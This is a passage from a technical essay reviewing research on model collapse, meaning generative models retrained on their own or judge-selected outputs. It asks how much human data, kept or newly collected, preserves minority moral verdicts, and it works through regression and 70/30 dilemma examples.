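Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories. They measured *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. For the smallest model, the losses were:

| How the next training set was made | 1st model | 4th model |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulate | 1.82 | 1.74 |
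| Replace, with a growing set | 1.82 | 2.18 |
| Replace | 1.82 | 2.39 |
| Accumulate, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| Replace, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 |

The order matches the regression results, and larger models showed the same difference between replace and accumulate. By the tenth model, the loss under replace had reached 2.91 at a temperature of 1 and 9.85 at 0.3. In terms of probability, the first model gave the correct next token about 16% on average, and those two later models gave it about 5% and 0.005%. (These are geometric averages, which is how the loss combines probabilities.)

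The runs at a temperature of 0.3 are the most relevant to developers who generate moral verdicts at low temperatures. Replacing the earlier data with model outputs did far more damage at this temperature than at 1, but adding the outputs to the earlier data prevented the damage for at least four rounds. This was an easy test, however, because TinyStories is model-written children's fiction and probably contained few unusual cases to lose. The experiment shows that accumulating data can keep a model close to GPT's stories, but it doesn't show that this preserves disagreement among people.

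The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. A model of the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules got much worse in the first round when its data was replaced and then barely changed, but it stayed about the same for eight rounds when data accumulated. A model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces ended up producing nearly identical pictures when its data was replaced. When data accumulated, its error still rose, but more slowly.

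The faces generated when model outputs were added to the original photographs also illustrate how a view could fade without disappearing. Later models still produced men and women, but they seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave a late model real photographs to reproduce, it could still draw the glasses and hats. They attribute the loss in new pictures to these details occupying a smaller part of the range from which the model generates them. A moral view could fade in the same way, so that a model can still state it when asked but hardly ever offers it unprompted. A test that only checks whether the model can express the view would miss the change.

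Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with much larger models. They fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion weights on HelpSteer2, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Each round added about 12,500 items. Over ten rounds, the models got worse at predicting the original data when new outputs replaced the earlier data, but stayed stable when new outputs were added to it.

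Accumulate-subsample keeps the training set at a constant size, which is probably closer to what a developer with a limited budget would do. In tests across five settings, including language model fine-tuning, it did worse than accumulate and better than replace, and its error usually levelled off.

Nearly all these experiments measured average error, which can hide the loss of rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had connected other kinds of collapse to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. They expect models trained on a mix of real and synthetic data to avoid runaway error but lose some rare cases, and they consider it unclear how many or how fast.

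### Does keeping data avoid collapse or only delay it?

Alemohammad and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic about kept data in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They compared three training loops for image models: one used only synthetic data, one also kept a fixed set of real images, and one added new real images each round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), they retrained every model from scratch, and only the loop with new images avoided degradation. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers wrote that fixed real data "only delays" the decline.

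Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same results differently. In the one experiment where synthetic images accumulated alongside the real ones, the distance between real and generated faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They argue that accumulating data avoids collapse because the error stops growing. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the dispute to definitions, since the other group counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth.

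Some other definitions of collapse concern the shape of the outputs. A model might produce less varied outputs, merge distinct groups of data, drop rare cases or invent things that the original data never contained. These can happen separately, so a training loop can collapse by some definitions and not by others. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes *mitigating* the decline, where error levels off above that of the first model, from *preventing* it. By that standard, accumulating data mitigates the decline in the regression example.

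*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model must not do much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. In the regression example, ten batches of human ratings would have cut the squared error to a tenth of the first model's. Accumulate leaves it at 1.55 times the first model's, which is more than 15 times the error with human ratings. A developer who could pay more people instead of using model-written data should consider this comparison, though one whose only alternative is no new data might reasonably ignore it.

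An experiment by Martínez and colleagues (2023) is harder to explain by differences in definition, because image quality deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that this seemed to happen only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the whole pool held. At that rate, the human share of the data falls to about 1% by the fifth model, compared with 20% when the batches are the same size. The experiment also used a much smaller dataset and a different kind of model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the discrepancy for future work.

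### When accumulation can fail

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the positive results for accumulating data well beyond linear models. They studied maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the settings that make the training data most probable and is also the basis of language-model pretraining. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model's distance from the truth stays below a limit that depends on the batch size but not on the number of rounds. The minimum batch size this requires grows slowly with the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 multiplies it by at most 16.

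Their conditions exclude models in which a small change in the settings causes a huge change in the outputs. They show why with an example that fails almost at once. The real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but leaves a tiny probability of producing a number between 2 and 3. However large the batches are, there is a fixed chance that at least one output lands there. If one does, the second model can make its training data most probable by placing a tall, narrow spike of probability on that number. A substantial part of its outputs then falls where no real data exist, even though half its training data are original.

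Barzilai and Shamir call such examples artificial and argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. They support some of the conditions with reasons, such as that language models never assign a word exactly zero probability. Their case is weaker for the condition that the data must distinguish any two nearby settings of the model's weights, because large networks can often produce the same outputs with different weights. The proof makes stable accumulation plausible for language models but does not establish it for any particular one.

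A more serious problem for moral data is that all these bounds assume each model's outputs are a fair sample of what it has learned. In the regression example, this means each new error *e*ᵢ must average zero, and Barzilai and Shamir's proof depends on a similar property. The one-point drift towards "acceptable" described earlier violates this requirement, so the drift grew without limit even under accumulate.

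Moral verdicts from language models already violate the assumption, since the models that Russo and colleagues tested gave the less common verdict too rarely even at a temperature of 1. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not test a temperature of 0, and they left human filtering of the outputs for future work. Developers rarely train on all of a model's outputs, and keeping only the answers a judge prefers pushes the error in the same direction every round.

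## Does keeping human data still work when a model selects among its own outputs?

Selection shifts a model's verdicts in the same direction every round, so the error limits in the last section, including the figure of 1.645 for accumulated data, no longer apply. Human data still help, but how developers keep them matters more. If every training set includes a fixed share of human data, the verdicts stop shifting at some distance from the human data. If developers instead keep a single batch of human data and add model outputs to it each round, the shift slows but doesn't stop.

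### When every round leans the same way

The simplest way for a model to select among its own outputs is to always give its likeliest answer, as the model that labelled every health worker a nurse did. Taori and Hashimoto use a property they call *consistent calibration* to distinguish such a model from one that samples its answers. A training method has this property if the model's answers stay within some small distance δ of its training data on whatever statistic a developer cares about, such as the share of "acceptable" verdicts. The same δ must hold whatever verdicts the training data contain. A good sampler can achieve a δ near zero, but a model that always gives its likeliest answer can't get below about 50 percentage points, because on a single case split 51 to 49 it raises the majority verdict's share from 51% to 100%.

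The bound on long-run bias is the point where the effects of the human and model labels cancel. In each round, people label *m* new items, the model labels *k*, and both batches join all the earlier data. If the data are already *B* points too lenient on average, the model's verdicts are up to *B* + δ points too lenient. Adding the *k* model verdicts raises the average leniency in proportion to *k*δ at most, and adding the *m* unbiased human verdicts lowers it in proportion to *mB*. These effects cancel when *B* = *k*δ/*m*. The model's verdicts are then up to *k*δ/*m* + δ points too lenient, which equals the limit of (*m* + *k*)/*m* times δ given earlier.

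If people contribute nothing after the first batch, *m* is zero and this limit disappears. A more detailed form of the bound still gives a figure for each round *t*:

δ × (1 + *k*/*n*₁ + *k*/*n*₂ + … + *k*/*n*ₜ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the size of the dataset in round *i*. Because the dataset grows by *k* items a round, the sum grows roughly like the logarithm of *t*. This growing upper bound means that the theorem no longer rules out drift, but it does not prove that a model drifts. The earlier example, where every model added one percentage point, shows that drift of that size is possible. If the original human batch also has *k* items, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is exactly the excess in that example.

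Taori and Hashimoto ran their loop on imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and the people taking part. They looked at activities where women made up 60% to 80% of the labels, or about 70% overall. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. In the same runs, activities with mostly male labels became more male, so much of the change could have cancelled out in a count of men and women across the whole dataset. Fresh human labels made little difference because the bias in a single round was so large. With a δ of 20 points and half the new labels human, the upper bound on "female" predictions is 110%, which is too high to exclude any result.

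Another of their experiments, which trained image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs, was much more stable. Over 90 rounds, the share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.3 points when people supplied half the new labels, and by 0.8 points when they supplied a fifth. These classifiers also gave only their top answer. But earlier research found that classifiers that fit every training label, even the odd ones, tend to reproduce the original proportions across groups of similar pictures. A language model might preserve a moral split in the same way, giving one fixed verdict on each case while its verdicts across many similar cases divide about 70 to 30.

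The researchers tested this idea by having GPT-2, a small language model, complete sentences. With beam search, the average number of quotation marks per completion (a sign of repetitive output) rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds. With a method close to sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When they trained the model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, the beam-search average ended at 0.8. But the model also became far worse at predicting new text, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) rose from 32 to 599.

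### What a judge does to the odds

Developers usually select more deliberately than this, by generating several answers and keeping the one a judge prefers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the next model trains on the chosen answers, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They were thinking of image generators such as Midjourney, which show users four pictures and let them pick one to enlarge. Public datasets already include pictures picked this way.

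In their setup, a model produces *K* candidates, and each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is its reward. If the next model learns the winners' distribution exactly, each output's new probability is its old one multiplied by

the average of *K* × *e*<sup>*r*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*</sup> + the sum of *e*<sup>*r*</sup> over the *K* − 1 rivals)

The average is over random draws of the rivals. This factor rises with the output's own reward and never exceeds *K*, because an output can at most be selected every time it is compared with rivals. A small *K* therefore limits how much one round can change.

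With a great many candidates, each round multiplies the odds between two verdicts by *e* to the power of the difference in their rewards. After *t* rounds, the total factor is *e* to the power of *t* times that difference. With a difference of only 0.1, fifty rounds of selection would turn even odds into 148 to 1. This is the earlier formula for reward training, with the number of rounds in place of β.

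Ferbach and colleagues proved that without human data, all the probability ends up on the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. The average of *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reward, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the model keeps changing as long as the judge scores some of its outputs above others. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original relative proportions. For example, a judge that scored only clarity, and scored clear arguments for either side of a dilemma equally, would not change the moral split.

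Few judges are likely to be that neutral, even when their criterion doesn't mention the thing that changes. Ferbach and colleagues showed this with an image generator trained on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 new images, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them. When the simulated user preferred aeroplanes, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds, as the theory predicts. The researchers then rewarded images that a separate classifier could label with high confidence, whatever the label. The proportions of the ten classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

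Individual images scored higher on a standard measure of realism in these runs, so a developer who checked outputs one at a time would have seen an improvement. The same could happen with moral data if a judge rewards confident, well-argued answers, because some verdicts are easier to argue for confidently.

In another run, the researchers added two real photographs for every selected image. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. So human data can keep a judge's selections from shifting the distribution, at least when two-thirds of the training set is human data.

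Their theorem about this case sets a limit on the KL divergence between the model and the human data:

KL divergence ≤ −log(1 − *L*(*K* − 1))

*L* is the number of model-written items per human item. The proof tracks the most over-represented output. If the model produces no output more than *R* times as often as people do, selection can multiply that ratio by at most *K*, and mixing in the human data then lowers it. The ratio stays bounded if mixing removes at least as much as selection can add, which requires *L* to be below 1/(*K* − 1). Model-written items must therefore make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, which is under half with two candidates and under a quarter with four, the number of candidates Midjourney shows. With two candidates and one model-written item for every two human ones, the limit is 0.69.

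Few developers who rely on model-written data would meet that condition, but failing to meet it does not mean that the loop collapses. Ferbach and colleagues ran smaller experiments with two candidates and equal amounts of real and selected data, which is exactly where the limit becomes infinite. The models remained stable and produced more of what the judge preferred. They do not state *K* for the photograph run, which the theorem covers only if *K* was two.

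The theorem also uses KL divergence averaged over the model's answers, which can stay small even when the model has lost a view that some people hold. The same mixture gives a simpler guarantee for the divergence averaged over human answers. If a fraction *a* of every training set is human, a model that learns the set exactly gives every answer at least *a* times as often as people do. This divergence is therefore at most log(1/*a*), however many candidates the judge chooses from. For 20% replay, the limit is 1.61 nats.

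Neither guarantee brings the model back to the human distribution. Ferbach and colleagues proved that even with human data in every round, the average of *e*<sup>*r*</sup> stays above its value in the human data unless the judge scores everything equally. They regard this as a benefit, and for picture quality it often is. But the model also permanently reflects the judge's preferences as well as those of the people who supplied the data. The judge's preferences may represent only a narrow group. According to the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of rated AI images, its raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

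### A dilemma that divides people 70 to 30

An invented example makes the difference between the ways of keeping data easier to see. Say 70% of people call an act acceptable and 30% call it wrong. Each round, a judge selects among a model's verdicts in a way that multiplies the majority's odds by 1.5. With many candidates, this corresponds to a judge that would pick the majority's verdict in 60% of head-to-head comparisons, so the preference is not extreme. A minority share of *s* among the model's answers becomes *s*/(1.5 − 0.5*s*) among the selected ones. Assume also that all batches are the same size, that each model reproduces its training data exactly, and that the batches are large enough to ignore chance. The share of answers that call the act wrong is then:

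| | Replace | Accumulate | 20% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2nd model | 22.2% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| 5th model | 7.8% | 20.9% | 15.8% |
| 10th model | 1.1% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 100th model | 0% | 8.7% | 13.6% |
| 1,000th model | 0% | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 13.6% |

When model outputs replace the human data, the odds of the minority verdict start at 3 to 7 and shrink by a third every round, so the verdict has almost disappeared by the tenth model. A majority among humans doesn't protect a verdict either. If the judge favored the minority verdict by the same amount, that verdict's share would rise from 30% to 94% over the same ten models.

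Accumulate follows nearly the same path, only much more slowly. When the *n*th model trains, the newest batch makes up 1/*n* of its data, so the minority share moves only 1/*n* as far as it would under replace. By the *n*th model, the share has moved about as far as 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* rounds of replacement would take it. That sum is 1.9 for the tenth model and 4.2 for the hundredth. Four rounds of replacement reduce the minority to 7.8%, close to the 8.7% that accumulate reaches at the hundredth model. (The figures differ slightly because many small steps are not quite the same as a few large ones.)

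The sum grows like the logarithm of the number of models. It has no upper limit, unlike the sum of squares that limited random error in the regression example, so the minority share eventually approaches zero. Accumulated data that stayed stable in tests without selection may therefore not stay stable with a judge.

Replay works differently because its human data always contributes 20% of 30%, or six percentage points, to the minority's share of the training set. The selected model outputs add another 7.6 points once the loop has settled, which gives the 13.6%. A stronger judge can reduce only the model outputs' contribution, so the minority's share can't fall below 6%. If selection tripled the majority's odds each round instead of multiplying them by 1.5, that share would settle at about 8.4%.

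In this example, accumulate preserves more of the minority view for the first 22 models, and replay preserves more from the 23rd on. Accumulate starts with a larger human share, but that share keeps shrinking while the judge's preference stays the same. A developer who expects only a few rounds could reasonably prefer accumulate. Over a long series of models, only replay's fixed human share keeps support for the minority view above a minimum level, and that support still falls to less than half of what it was among people.

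### Can a good judge take the place of human data?

If selection moves a model towards whatever the judge prefers, a developer might hope that a good enough judge would make human training data unnecessary. There is decent evidence that this can work for questions with correct answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, which proposed 50 answers per problem. At least one answer was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of problems, but the answer the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. The model often produced a good answer but had no reliable way to pick it out.

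Feng and colleagues also proved that selection can work even when the judge makes many mistakes. They analyzed a yes-or-no task with unlimited data. If the judge keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, the next model becomes perfectly accurate as long as fewer than 75% of the original labels were wrong. Above 75%, it becomes wrong every time, because the new model learns whichever label is more common among those the judge kept.

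That works very well for arithmetic, where the minority label is a mistake. On a contested dilemma, the same process could turn a judge's slight preference into unanimous verdicts, and there would be no independent answer to check them against. A more capable model is also not necessarily a better judge. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries, training on those selected by the newer Llama-3 gave worse results than training on those selected by Llama-2 itself.

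Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of selection using linear regression, as in the accumulation proofs. They added a *verifier* that accepts or rejects each synthetic data point based on a prior range of plausible answers. The centre of that range may or may not be the truth. Apart from random error, each round of filtering multiplies the distance between the model's estimate and that centre by some factor ρ below 1, so the influence of the original data shrinks geometrically. If ρ were 0.9, about 1.5% of the initial squared distance would remain after 20 rounds. With enough new data in later rounds, the random error also disappears and the estimate converges to the centre.

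If the centre is the truth, the model keeps improving. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model improves at first, because filtering removes random error, and then stalls or gets worse as the bias becomes the main source of error. If the verifier is heavily biased, the model ends up worse than it started. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model reaches the centre but not where the centre is. Yi and colleagues worry most about the slightly biased case, and it should worry anyone who judges such a loop by its first few rounds, when the results may look very good.

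In one experiment, an image generator was first trained on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained for 40 rounds on its own best outputs, as chosen by a verifier that had learned from 60,000 real digits. It scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real digits. Without the verifier, quality declined severely. With verifiers trained on fewer real digits, quality levelled off early or got worse.

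This loop still relied on real data, because the 60,000 digits removed from the training set were used to build the verifier. In a second experiment, on news summaries, the verifier compared each synthetic summary with a reference summary for the same article, so it used the original data in every round. A moral training loop could do something similar with a judge trained on human verdicts, but every gap or bias in that judge would affect every later model. If a model judges outputs against a written constitution, the loop moves towards that model's reading of the constitution, which may differ from what the people who wrote it meant. The Google DeepMind experiment, in which the judge apparently mattered more than the novels, fits this account.

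Moral disagreement also makes selection harder. Yi and colleagues assume a single best set of values for the model to learn, but acknowledge that such a target may not exist for natural language. When a dilemma divides people 70 to 30, the target is that proportion, and a judge that accepts or rejects one answer at a time cannot detect whether a batch contains too few dissenting answers.

Yi and colleagues had a similar problem with the digits, because the ones that were easy to draw would have displaced the others. They solved it by keeping the best 10% of each digit separately. Developers could do the same with moral data, selecting the best-argued answers within each verdict so that the judge could improve the reasoning without changing the proportion of answers that reach each verdict. They would still need human data to know what those proportions should be, and they would have to trust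 the judge to recognise a good argument for a verdict it disfavours.

### Two judges with different values

A developer could instead use several judges that disagree. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, adapted the setup of Ferbach and colleagues by switching at random between two rewards, using one for a fraction *q* of the choices and the other for the rest. Under certain conditions, the model settles on a mixture of the two rewards' top-scoring outputs instead of collapsing to one side, even with no human data after the start. The first side's share approaches *q* when each reward scores its own side's outputs much higher than the other's and every choice involves many candidates.

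When a view becomes rare, it gets a large boost whenever its own judge decides, because its few remaining examples are chosen over many others. The boost is smaller for a view that has become too common. These effects balance when each view's share matches how often its judge decides.

The final shares depend on *q*, not on how many people held each view at the start. If developers gave the two sides of the 70/30 dilemma equal time, the model would end up near 50/50. Falahati and colleagues show that the result satisfies a weighted form of Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing gains fairly. But the weights come from *q*, so the result is only as fair as the choice of *q*. To choose it well, a developer would need to know how many people hold each view.

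The protection covers only the views that some judge rewards. Every other view loses at least a fixed proportion of its probability each round. If one judge rewards honesty and the other rewards kindness, answers that appeal mainly to loyalty or fairness will become less likely, unless both judges happen to score them well. For example, when two of three automatic raters of image quality selected the images in an experiment, the variation in the third rater's scores fell to roughly the level seen with a single judge. Replay also protects views that nobody thought to write a reward for, because it returns every view in the human data to the training set.

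A judge that sometimes rewards the other side's answers also weakens the protection. Suppose each judge gives the view it disfavours at most a tenth of the weight it gives its own. By the formula of Falahati and colleagues, a view whose judge decides 30% of the choices ends up with between 22% and 33% of the answers. If its judge decides less than 10% of the choices, the theorem no longer guarantees that the view survives.

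The number of candidates may be an even bigger practical problem. In a simplified calculation, every answer expresses one of two views, and each judge picks its own view whenever at least one candidate expresses it. When a view is rare, its chance of appearing among *K* candidates is about *K* times its share. If the judge that favors it makes a fraction *q* of the choices, its share is multiplied by about *qK* each round, so the view dies out if *q* is below 1/*K*. If that judge makes 30% of the choices, the view's final share is zero with two candidates, about 12% with four and about 29% with ten.

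The results on CIFAR-10 look more like the small-*K* cases than the ideal one. Falahati and colleagues trained an image generator for 25 rounds, with rewards that each favoured one class of picture. Their measure of variety, entropy, converts into an equivalent number of equally common classes:

| How the judges shared the choices | Equivalent number of classes, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One judge only | 1.0 |
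| Two judges, 70% and 30% | 1.0 |
| Two judges, 60% and 40% | 2.2 |
| Two judges, 50% each | 3.0 |
| Five judges, 20% each | 5.4 |

When the choices were split 70/30, the images were about as uniform as with a single judge, although the theory for large *K* predicts a 70/30 mixture. The cause could be too few candidates per choice or the small number of images kept each round. The method worked well for evenly matched preferences but failed for a 30% minority, which is the case where moral data most need protection.

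The closest experiment to ordinary chatbot training retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on selected answers, using one judge for helpfulness and one for safety. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Alternating equally between the two judges kept both scores competitive. It also kept the wording more varied, with about 60% of word pairs distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single judge. The model still got worse at predicting ordinary text, though by less than with one judge. These results are encouraging about balancing goals, but helpfulness and safety are broad goals that most people share, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether two opposed answers to the same moral question would both survive.

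### When models train on one another's outputs

These results all concern one model in a closed loop, but on the open web, models from different developers also learn from each other's text. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs, with people selecting some of the synthetic data. When a single model trains alone, more selection by its users makes it fit their preferences better. With two models, more selection can have the opposite effect, because a change in the first model's outputs alters the second model's training data, and the second model's outputs then become training data for the first. If the two groups of users want different things, this feedback may cancel or outweigh the original improvement.

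Human data help stabilise training here too. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under standard mathematical assumptions, both models settle at a single stable point if each trains on a large enough share of real data in every round. Real data also counteracted drift in a simulation of larger networks, reported in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026). But stability only means that the models have stopped changing, so a developer who keeps a generous share of human moral data could still end up with a model that partly reflects the preferences of another company's users.

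## How much human data does each round need, and must it be new?

If developers don't select among a model's outputs, theoretical answers about how much human data they need range from any fixed share above zero to more than 99.99% of the training set. The answers differ partly because the results guarantee different outcomes and assume different sources of human data. The newest results, from 2026, suggest that even a small share of newly collected human data eventually brings a model back to the human distribution. But at a share of 10% or 20%, that can take a very long time.

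### From two-thirds human to almost none

An early threshold came from Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. In their loop, every round reuses one fixed archive of real data and adds λ items from the latest model for each real item. They proved that a model that starts close to the best one it could learn will move back towards it if

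λ(1 + *L*ε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between that best model and the real data, while *L* and α describe how the fit changes near that model. If a type of model can represent the data perfectly, ε is zero, so λ must be below 1/2, which means real data must make up more than two-thirds of the training set. At 80% real data, each round cuts the remaining distance to a third or less.

The proof assumes unlimited samples, and its condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In experiments, an image generator stayed stable on CIFAR-10 even when half its data was synthetic. On a dataset of faces, the same type of generator was stable only when λ was below about 1/2.

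Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much harsher conclusion. They found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In linear regression with far more items than features, the error on real data is about

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where *n* is the number of items, *d* the number of features, σ² the noise in the answers, *p* the synthetic share and *c*² the average squared gap between the synthetic source and the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If a model's verdicts are 20 points too lenient and make up a tenth of the data, the pooled verdicts are two points too lenient, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion.

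This lower limit on the error can be tiny. With 100 features and σ² and *c*² both equal to 1, a 1% synthetic share adds as much error as noise does only when the training set reaches a million items. With a 10% share, that happens at 10,000 items. So any lasting synthetic share does some harm in this setting, but the harm from 1% would be hard to detect in most moral datasets.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, studied models that choose from a fixed list of outputs, which is closer to moral verdicts than regression is. Each round adds μ new human items per model-written item and keeps all earlier data. An earlier bound for this loop used straight-line distance, which makes very different distributions look alike when there are many possible outputs. For example, if two groups never give the same answer and each spreads its answers evenly over half of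 10,000 possibilities, the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues instead used the *Fisher-Rao distance*, which is based on the square roots of the probabilities and is always at its maximum when two groups have no answers in common.

Their new bound on μ rises steeply as the rarest output becomes rarer. With a temperature of 1 and no training error, it is roughly 2/δ², where δ is the rarest output's share of the human data. For a view held by 1% of people, that means more than 20,000 human items for every model-written one.

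No developer could meet that condition and still get much use from synthetic data, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Under the same two assumptions, the model in the equation that Marchi and colleagues analyse moves towards the human distribution at a speed proportional to μ, so it reaches that distribution for any μ above zero. The figure of 20,000 comes from the method of proof.

Human data matters much more at low temperatures, even when nobody selects among the outputs. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the model's odds between two verdicts. If 30% of people hold the minority view and human verdicts make up 20% of each new batch, the equation gives a minority share in the data that settles at about 6%. To keep that share at 25%, human verdicts would have to make up 75% of each batch.

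Two other results from 2026 are more encouraging. In both, each round adds new human data and new model outputs to everything collected so far, and training does not distinguish between them. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) covers any model whose distance from the truth shrinks at least as fast as *n*<sup>−*p*</sup> when it trains on *n* human items. (This *p* is a rate, not the synthetic share above.) If humans supply any fixed share *h* above zero of each new batch, the distance after *t* rounds shrinks at least as fast as the slower of *t*<sup>−*p*</sup> and *t*<sup>−*h*</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor when *p* and *h* are equal.

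Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out the exact speed for the mean of a bell curve, and it matches this bound. When *h* is above 1/2, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the total number of items, just as it would with purely human data. When *h* is below 1/2, it shrinks like *N*<sup>−2*h*</sup>. The amount of data needed to halve the squared error is then:

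| Human share of each new batch | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Above 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5.7 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | About a million billion times |

The error can also rise before it falls. In an example that started with 20 human items and added ten items per round, a tenth of them from humans, the error first rose by 25%. Someone who checked only the early rounds might wrongly conclude that the human data were not helping.

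Turgeman and Tirer also found that the model converges to the true distribution if and only if a particular sum grows without limit. Each round adds to this sum the number of new human items divided by the size of the whole pool after that round. Any fixed human share meets this condition, and so does a share that falls slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share of about 1/ln *t* in round *t* works, but 1/√*t* does not. In round 10,000, the first is about 11% and the second is 1%.

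Whether the condition is met also depends on how fast the pool grows. Collecting 1,000 new human verdicts every round is enough if the model-written batches stay the same size. If the whole pool doubles every round, the fractions halve each time and their sum stays finite, so 1,000 verdicts per round are not enough.

In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. When all the text after the start came from the model, the variety of its phrases fell almost to zero. When a tenth of each round's text was new human writing, the variety largely survived and the model kept getting better at predicting unseen text. But the experiment measured wording and prediction, so it provides little evidence about whether a minority opinion would survive.

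### Why the answers disagree

| | Human data | Human share required | What that share guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | One fixed archive | Over 67%, if the model can fit the data perfectly | The model stays near the best one it could learn |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One batch, mixed with a flawed source | Approaching 100% | Error falls towards zero as data grow |
| Marchi and colleagues | New every round | Over 99.99%, for a view held by 1% | The model approaches a stable point |
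| Wang and colleagues | New every round | Any fixed share | The model approaches the human distribution |
| Turgeman and Tirer | New every round | Any fixed share, or one that falls slowly enough | The model approaches the human distribution |

*Strong Model Collapse* conflicts most sharply with the last two rows, and the conflict depends on whether the synthetic source improves. In the regression formula, *c*² does not change with the amount of data. In the 2026 loops, new human data improve each model and therefore its outputs, and the worse outputs of early models become a smaller part of the pool.

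Moral data probably involve both kinds of error. New human verdicts can correct a split that is wrong because the first batch happened to contain too few dissenters. They can't be relied on to correct the 25-point gap that Russo and colleagues found, which goes beyond sampling error and behaves more like *c*². *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in image generators that receive a fixed share of new real data every round. Truncation error alone is enough to make the model drift progressively away from the real data.

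### Does the number of human items matter more than their share?

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on many mixtures of real and synthetic answers. The real answers came from HelpSteer2, and a model fine-tuned on that dataset wrote the synthetic ones. The number of real answers explained 59% of the variation in how well the models predicted real answers, while their share of the mixture explained 34%. Both effects were statistically significant.

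With 1,024 real items or fewer, adding a small amount of synthetic data improved the model, and around 1,024 synthetic items worked best. With more real items, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse. A purely real dataset could even be more useful than a mixed one with ten times as many real items.

The regression formula helps to explain this pattern. Take ten features, σ² = 1 and *c*² = 0.1, and double the dataset by adding as many synthetic items as there are real ones:

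| Real items | Error with real items only | Error after doubling with synthetic items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.026 |

The synthetic share is 50% in both rows. With 100 real items, noise is the main source of error, and adding synthetic items averages it out even if they are slightly wrong. With 10,000, there is little noise left to remove, so most of the error comes from the synthetic source.

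A moral dataset can be large overall but have very little data on each question, as Scruples does. Model-written verdicts might therefore help a model learn what people generally think about, say, broken promises, but distort its estimate of how people divide over a particular broken promise. The experiment measured average prediction over one round of mixing, so it would not have detected that distortion.

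### Replaying an archive or collecting new data

Human data don't need to be new to keep a training loop stable. Bertrand and colleagues proved their stability result for a single archive, and accumulating model outputs alongside an archive also limits random error. But an archive can't correct its own sampling errors. For the bell curve, Turgeman and Tirer proved that if no human data arrive after the first batch, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value.

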